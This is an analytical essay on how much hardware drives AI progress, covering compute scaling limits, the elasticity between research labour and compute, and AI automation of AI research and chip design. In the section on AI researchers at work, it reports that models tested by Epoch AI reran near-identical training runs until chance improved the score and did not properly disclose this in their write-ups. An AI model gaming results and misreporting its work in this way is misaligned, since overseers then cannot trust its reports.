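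The experiments also have large gaps. They used far less computation than the models they are supposed to explain. Ho says an earlier version of the analysis extrapolated its results by a factor of about 100,000, which he calls heroic. The researchers didn't test the effect of data, and they stopped at 2023, before models that reason at length became common. Ho also notes that AI improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale.

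### Retraining GPT-2

Cheaper hardware can greatly reduce the cost of reproducing a given model. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a small model, cost roughly $43,000–50,000 to train in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes about a factor of ten of this reduction to cheaper hardware and a factor of three to training with fewer operations. If the original cost was $50,000, the remaining factor of about 2.5 came from things such as keeping the chips busier.

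By that estimate, hardware accounted for just over half of the saving, measured in logarithms. But Gundlach used a peak speed for the H100 that is twice the 989 trillion operations per second in the tests by Lau and colleagues. With the lower speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5-fold and its share of the saving is around 40%. Gundlach warns that the historical costs and the number of operations could each be wrong by a factor of four.

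Gundlach also studied a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size as fast as possible, always on eight H100s and with the same data. Because the hardware never changes, the gains come from software. Since the contest began in 2024, its records have added up to a gain of roughly 30-fold. Gundlach treats this as a stand-in for all the progress on GPT-2-style models from 2019 to 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Making better use of the chips added only about 10%, though the first entry was already well tuned.

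### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence progress by affecting which algorithms researchers pursue. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea sometimes succeeds because it suits the computers available at the time, even if another idea is better. Researchers had backpropagation, the main method for training neural networks, by the 1980s, but these networks didn't overtake rival approaches until around 2012, after people had started training them on graphics chips. IBM's TrueNorth chip may have failed to catch on for a similar reason, since it used a kind of neural network that ran poorly on other computers.

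If Hooker is right, the growth accounting can't measure hardware's most important effect, its influence on which methods researchers pursue. GPUs do matrix multiplication quickly, so researchers look for methods that consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and chipmakers then build even better circuits for it. A new device might make a different family of algorithms practical, and its price-performance on today's models would then greatly understate its value. Bramhavar's hope that ARIA's devices would enable new algorithms depends on a similar effect.

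Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are some evidence against the strongest version of the hardware lottery argument, which is that algorithms succeed only because they suit the available hardware. Transformers do suit GPUs well, because they process many tokens at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next. But the researchers compared the two by counting operations, which removes the benefit of running quickly on a GPU. The Transformer still performed better, and by a larger margin at larger scales, so it seems to have been a better algorithm as well as a better fit for the hardware.

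A weaker form of Hooker's argument could still be true. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might narrow the gap. Researchers could have neglected LSTMs because of the hardware available. The experiment also compares only two famous algorithms, so it provides no evidence about ideas that researchers abandoned early because no suitable machine existed.

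### What a hardware gain is worth in years

If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a single hardware gain of G is equivalent to

years of growth = ln(G) / ln(g)

At 4.5-fold growth a year, a 10-fold gain equals about 1.5 years of growth. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5-fold and both ends of its interval.

| One-off gain | Growth of 4-fold a year | 5-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
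| 1.33-fold | 2.5 months | 2.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

The first row is the earlier example, in which a new component reduced a quarter of a system's cost by a factor of 100. The last row is ARIA's target for Scaling Compute.

Commercial chips, improving at 49% a year, would take almost six years to achieve a 10-fold gain. Training compute grows that much in only 1.4 years because developers also increase their spending so quickly.

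A 10-fold hardware gain accounts for even less of total progress when algorithmic improvements are included. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the hardware gain equals about ten months of progress. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, it equals about seven months.

These figures assume that developers keep their previous spending plans and put the whole saving into larger training runs. If they cut their budgets instead, they would get the same models for less money. If cheaper computation attracted more investment, the gain would be worth more than the table shows. The figures also assume that the gain applies to the cost of a complete training system, measured against the commercial chips on sale when the new device arrives. Factories would also have to make enough of the new chips to supply the largest training runs, and few of the devices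 in seedling projects could be made in those quantities for many years.

Better hardware now improves AI by making inference cheaper, as well as by increasing training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from a 10-fold increase in training compute, though their answers cost much more to produce. Cheaper inference makes those answers affordable, but neither of the two equations includes it.

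### Who benefits from cheaper computation

A hardware gain can let more people build existing models or let the leading developers build better ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. In their model, a developer's money buys operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and the operations produce performance at a rate that depends on the algorithm:

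performance = algorithm(hardware(investment))

When either function improves, the same performance costs less, which is called the access effect. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. Every developer can also get higher performance from the same budget, which is called the performance effect.

The largest investors usually reach a new ability first. As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies and eventually individuals can reach it too, but by then the leaders have moved further ahead. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new technology. When they relax these assumptions, the leaders' advantage grows, because leaders raise their spending faster, keep some algorithms secret and design their own chips. The later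 finding that some algorithms work best at large scale also suggests a greater advantage for the leaders.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Once a program can recognise almost every handwritten digit, more computation makes little difference, and smaller developers can catch up. The same is true of a voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed set of commands.

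Many edge devices have jobs of this kind, so a better edge chip would mainly have an access effect, and only on using models, not training them. Most of MicroE4AI's hardware projects therefore aimed to spread existing abilities to new places. A cheaper training chip, like the one ARIA wanted, could have both effects, although the richest companies would probably buy most of the chips.

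## Will hardware set the pace of AI capability from here?

Hardware will probably limit AI more tightly in the 2030s than it does now, because developers can't keep multiplying their spending on training by 3.5 every year. Money, electricity and chip supply will likely run short well before ordinary transistors reach their physical limits. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI systems that do research can make up for scarce computing power with better ideas. If they can't, cheaper computation will become more valuable as those systems improve.

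### How much better ordinary chips can get

Ordinary chips can still become much more energy-efficient before they reach physical limits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy a digital chip needs to switch its transistors, charge its wires and make up for leakage. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or 4,700 TOPS/W, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, chips would reach that limit in about 16 years, around 2039.

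Engineers may run out of affordable improvements long before then. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision numbers, argued that they nearly have. He wrote that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and he attributed later gains to features that chipmakers can add only once, such as matrix circuits and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thought that improvements to whole racks would help for only a little longer.

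Dettmers is clearly right that the gains from lower precision are running out. Using fewer bits per number accounted for a factor of 32 in the 5,000-fold rise in Nvidia's peak speed. Going from four bits to one would allow only two more halvings, which might add perhaps another factor of four, and would make models less accurate.

His date of 2018 is harder to defend. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance excludes gains from lower precision, yet it has doubled every year since buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth was slow before that, so Blackwell could be another one-off. Two more generations of chips should make it much clearer whether it is.

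Ordinary digital circuits are still far from their physical limit, which also weakens one argument for exotic devices. The stacked flash chip from IBM and Micron reached 4.2 TOPS/W, about a thousandth of what Ho and his colleagues think ordinary digital circuits could eventually achieve. The better argument for such a device is that it avoids fetching weights from a separate memory, because newer manufacturing processes have done little to reduce the energy this takes.

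### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade, with wide margins of error on all four estimates.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip manufacturing | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
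| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power was the tightest constraint, but it still allowed a training run about 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. In chip manufacturing, the researchers worried more about advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory than about printing transistors.

The researchers based their power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on about 16,000 GPUs drawing some 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 5,000 times as much computation. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the speed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the increase in power from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold, or a little under 6 gigawatts, which is roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

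So far, the size of training runs has grown at close to the forecast's assumed rate of about 4-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, that rate gives 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the model xAI released that month. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated growth of 5-fold a year since 2020, slightly above the assumed rate. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 3-fold a year from Grok 4.

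The forecast was less useful as a guide to capability, because it estimated how large training runs could become, not whether developers would want the largest one possible. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that don't reason at length have improved by 6 points a year.

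A limit on the largest training run would therefore slow AI less than seemed likely in 2024. Chips still matter, since some of the demand for them has moved from training to inference.

### When spending stops growing

Developers may run short of money before they run short of power. ARIA put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million in 2024. If that cost kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about £15 billion in 2028 and £184 billion in 2030. A few companies could perhaps pay £15 billion, but £184 billion would be hard to justify unless AI were already earning enormous revenue. Epoch AI said in 2024 that scaling to 2030 depended on whether developers would invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

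Slower growth in spending would make better hardware more important. The table assumes that price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year and varies only the growth in spending. The last column shows how many years of growth in training compute a 10-fold hardware gain would equal.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in training compute | Share from price-performance | Value of a 10-fold gain |
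|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 24% | 1.4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 37% | 2.1 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 69% | 4.0 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 100% | 5.8 years |

If spending levelled off, training compute would grow much more slowly, and all of its growth would come from cheaper chips. An invention that saves developers less than a year and a half today could then save them almost six years. This assumes that commercial chips keep improving at the same rate, but a fall in spending might slow that improvement too, since chipmakers fund new designs from their sales.

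### Electricity without enough chips

China offers a partial test of what happens when chips are scarce but electricity is abundant. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Chinese site had about 7% as much computing capacity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

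A 14-fold shortfall equals about 1.7 years of growth in training compute at the recent rate of 5-fold a year. If hardware alone determined capability, a developer confined to the Chinese site should be at least that far behind one with sole use of Colossus 2. This comparison is imperfect because developers can spread their work over several sites, and some Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

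Chinese models are more competitive than the gap between the two sites might suggest. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including some from Google and OpenAI, on 220 professional tasks. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the most economic value. But the researchers could test only models they could run on their own machines, which excluded the strongest American ones.

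The same study suggests that a shortage of electricity depends partly on how people use it. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much value per task as GLM 5.2 with 23% of the energy. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity and plenty of suitable tasks could therefore get about 2.5 times as much value from the weaker model. Extra hardware could also waste energy. With another model, eight H100 chips finished the work only 22% sooner than one did but used 3.2 times the energy.

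These results depend heavily on the grading. A small AI model graded the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. The weaker model also can't help with tasks that only the stronger one can do, and those tasks matter most for the pace of new capabilities.

If money, power or chips do become the main limit, a seedling begun in early 2027 could produce a device at a good time. The device would reach the market around 2034 if it took the seven years assumed earlier, or 2041 if it took 14 years, as the FinFET did. Both dates fall after spending on training would have to slow down.

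The most useful chip need not be the most efficient. Where advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory is scarce, a chip that needs neither adds to the total supply of computation, even if it is no better than a GPU. ARIA asked for something like this when it sought cheaper training that didn't rely mainly on the most advanced factories. In a country with spare electricity, even a fairly inefficient chip could help if ordinary factories could make it in large numbers.

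### Can researchers replace computing power?

The main argument against a hardware limit is that better software can keep improving AI on existing chips. In the past, much of this kind of improvement has come from better training methods. AI systems could soon do far more research work than people do, and some forecasters expect this to bring very rapid progress even if the number of chips stays fixed.

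Sceptics point out that AI researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant researchers with one GPU between them would spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe the disagreement with a formula for research output:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and a sets how much weight each has. The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

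elasticity = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If L becomes enormous while K stays at 1, the second term disappears and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited research labour would only double output. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and a hundred times as much labour raises output about 30-fold. Adding more labour would keep raising output without limit.

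| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The inputs are complements, useful mainly in combination, if their elasticity of substitution is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1. Whether software alone could produce runaway progress depends heavily on which they are.

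Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on prices. If computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy a lot more computing power per researcher. In symbols,

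ln(K/L) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

Two ways of measuring K gave contradictory results. When K was the amount of research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. When K was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and the company responds by buying 100 times as much per researcher. The elasticity is ln(100)/ln(10), or 2. Now suppose the largest models also become 100 times bigger over the same years. A full-size experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher can run only as many as before. The elasticity is zero, because the ratio of experiments to researchers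 stayed the same while the price rose.

The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. People have sped up the training of GPT-2 on eight chips, which shows that small experiments can find real improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes of the past decade helped much more at large scale, so a researcher testing them on a tiny model could have badly underestimated them. The truth is probably somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, but data from four companies over eleven years are not enough to show where. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems doing research may use compute differently.

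### AI researchers at work in 2026

Companies have begun to publish evidence on how much AI speeds up their own research, and OpenAI's figures are among the most detailed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The source of these figures, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

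In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue that forecasts of rapid self-improvement are far too optimistic. One extrapolation from benchmarks implied that in September 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

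Naam's comparison is a useful correction to benchmark scores, which come from well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. But 80% reliability is a demanding standard when some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are quick to spot.

They sometimes take a lot of compute to spot. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on an eight-GPU server. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

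Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but didn't match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments.

More chips would probably not have made these attempts succeed, because the models lacked good ideas and wasted some of the computing power they had. A lack of research skill limited the models in this test. This suggests that better AI researchers could reduce the need for hardware by using good judgement to avoid pointless experiments. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

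The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

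The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

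Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it doesn't yet settle how easily research labour can replace computing power. Suppose the rate of improvement were a fair measure of research output. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, an output of 1.9 would require 19 times the original research labour, and the company would be close to the ceiling of 2. With an elasticity of 2, it would require only about three times the labour, and there would be no ceiling. A much larger acceleration without faster growth in computing power would be strong evidence for the higher elasticity. A long plateau near the current level would favour the lower one, though models could also plateau for other reasons.

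Google's evidence suggests that hardware will set the pace. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the company's trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

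Google's view may already have shifted. Its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

These accounts could all be accurate, since OpenAI counted completed tasks, METR measured benchmark scores, and Google looked at the whole process from idea to finished model. If AI makes one part of that process much faster, people and experiments will still limit the speed of the rest. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' poor judgement. It also reports that the researchers sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but that AI helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

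### What automated research would do to the value of chips

Research agents also run on chips, so better inference hardware would increase the supply of research labour as well as the number of experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. On average, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. If inference became ten times cheaper, the company could run ten times as many agents for the same money.

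In the formula, cheaper chips raise both K and L. If both double, output doubles whatever the elasticity. The elasticity matters when software improvements increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips.

When compute and labour are complements, abundant AI researchers make hardware more valuable. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited labour, output approaches 2K, where K is the computing power available for experiments, so a 10-fold hardware gain produces 10 times as much research. With only today's labour (L = 1), the same gain would raise output from 1 to about 1.8. People who expect AI to take over most research, but also expect it to still need large experiments, should especially value better chips.

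Whether a seedling is well timed depends on whether AI labour substitutes for computing power or complements it. If it substitutes well, software may drive most of the progress between now and 2034, and a device that arrives then will mainly help people run capable models cheaply. If it is a complement, the device could arrive when many AI researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. To shorten that wait, the device would have to work for training or large-scale inference, so a chip for sensors or drones would not help.

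### How AI could speed up hardware

AI might also remove the hardware limit itself, by designing better chips and helping to build them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI. Some improvements take effect immediately, and others have to wait for a new training run, which takes months.
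- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, and the next models run on them. Factories have to make the new chips first, so each round takes much longer.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more chip factories and the machines and power plants that supply them. This is the slowest loop, because it involves construction and heavy equipment.

A feedback loop in AI research speeds up only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, that each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, and that each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. If research output rises in proportion to the number of researchers, software progress explodes, with successive doublings taking 12, 9, 7 and 5 months. If instead the number of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and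 labour is 0.5, progress slows even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate, and the doublings take about 12, 14, 17 and 23 months.

More or better chips could prevent the slowdown, so the two hardware loops matter even though they start later. New designs could also spread quickly once factories are making them. The world's AI arithmetic capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so if no old chips were retired, about 62% of the capacity at the end of that year was new.

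AI already helps with chip design, though the published evidence shows much less than full automation. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes its uses at several stages. Engineers arrange blocks of circuitry on the chip, connect them with wires, and check the result against thousands of manufacturing rules. Repeated rounds of wiring, simulation and checking can delay a large design by weeks. Machine learning has had some success at arranging the blocks. Fast approximate models predict a design's speed and power use without a full simulation, and language models help write the rule checks.

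The same researchers list serious obstacles. AI tools often fail on designs or manufacturing processes that differ from their training data, and they struggle with the detailed wiring of large chips. Good training data are scarce because companies rarely share their designs. The workshop took place in December 2024, though its report came out in 2026, and language models have improved considerably since then. The lack of data is less likely than the other problems to have gone away, because it comes from commercial secrecy.

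Digital design has standard building blocks and mature software, but Chen and colleagues say that the design of analogue and radio-frequency circuits is still largely manual. AI tools may therefore speed up the next GPU sooner than they speed up an analogue memory chip, the kind of device that seedlings typically explore. Chen and colleagues recommend that the National Science Foundation pay for shared data, open tools and public tests of AI on design tasks. The tests would include analogue circuits, which could help new devices catch up.

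Faster design can't shorten the time a factory needs. Suppose that half of a chip's development time is spent on design and half on manufacturing, testing and increasing production. If AI makes the design work 10 times faster, the whole project is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant design would only double the speed. A new material adds delay, because a laboratory has to make samples and wait to see how they age. Modelling can reduce the number of samples, but measuring a memory cell's drift over 30 days still takes 30 days unless engineers find a reliable way to accelerate the test.

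AI could still bring a seedling's product to market sooner. If it cut the wait from seven years to four, a project begun in early 2027 would reach the market in 2031. If commercial chips kept improving by 40% a year, a device with a 10-fold advantage today would still be 2.6 times better than them after four years, but slightly worse after seven.

But commercial chipmakers would use the same AI tools, and they have more design data and money. If those tools helped commercial chips double in performance every year, the device would arrive in 2031 with only 63% of its rivals' performance, despite taking three years less to develop. A 1,000-fold advantage would shrink to about 60-fold. If AI does speed up hardware, public agencies will have even less reason to pay for 10-fold improvements that compete directly with commercial chips.
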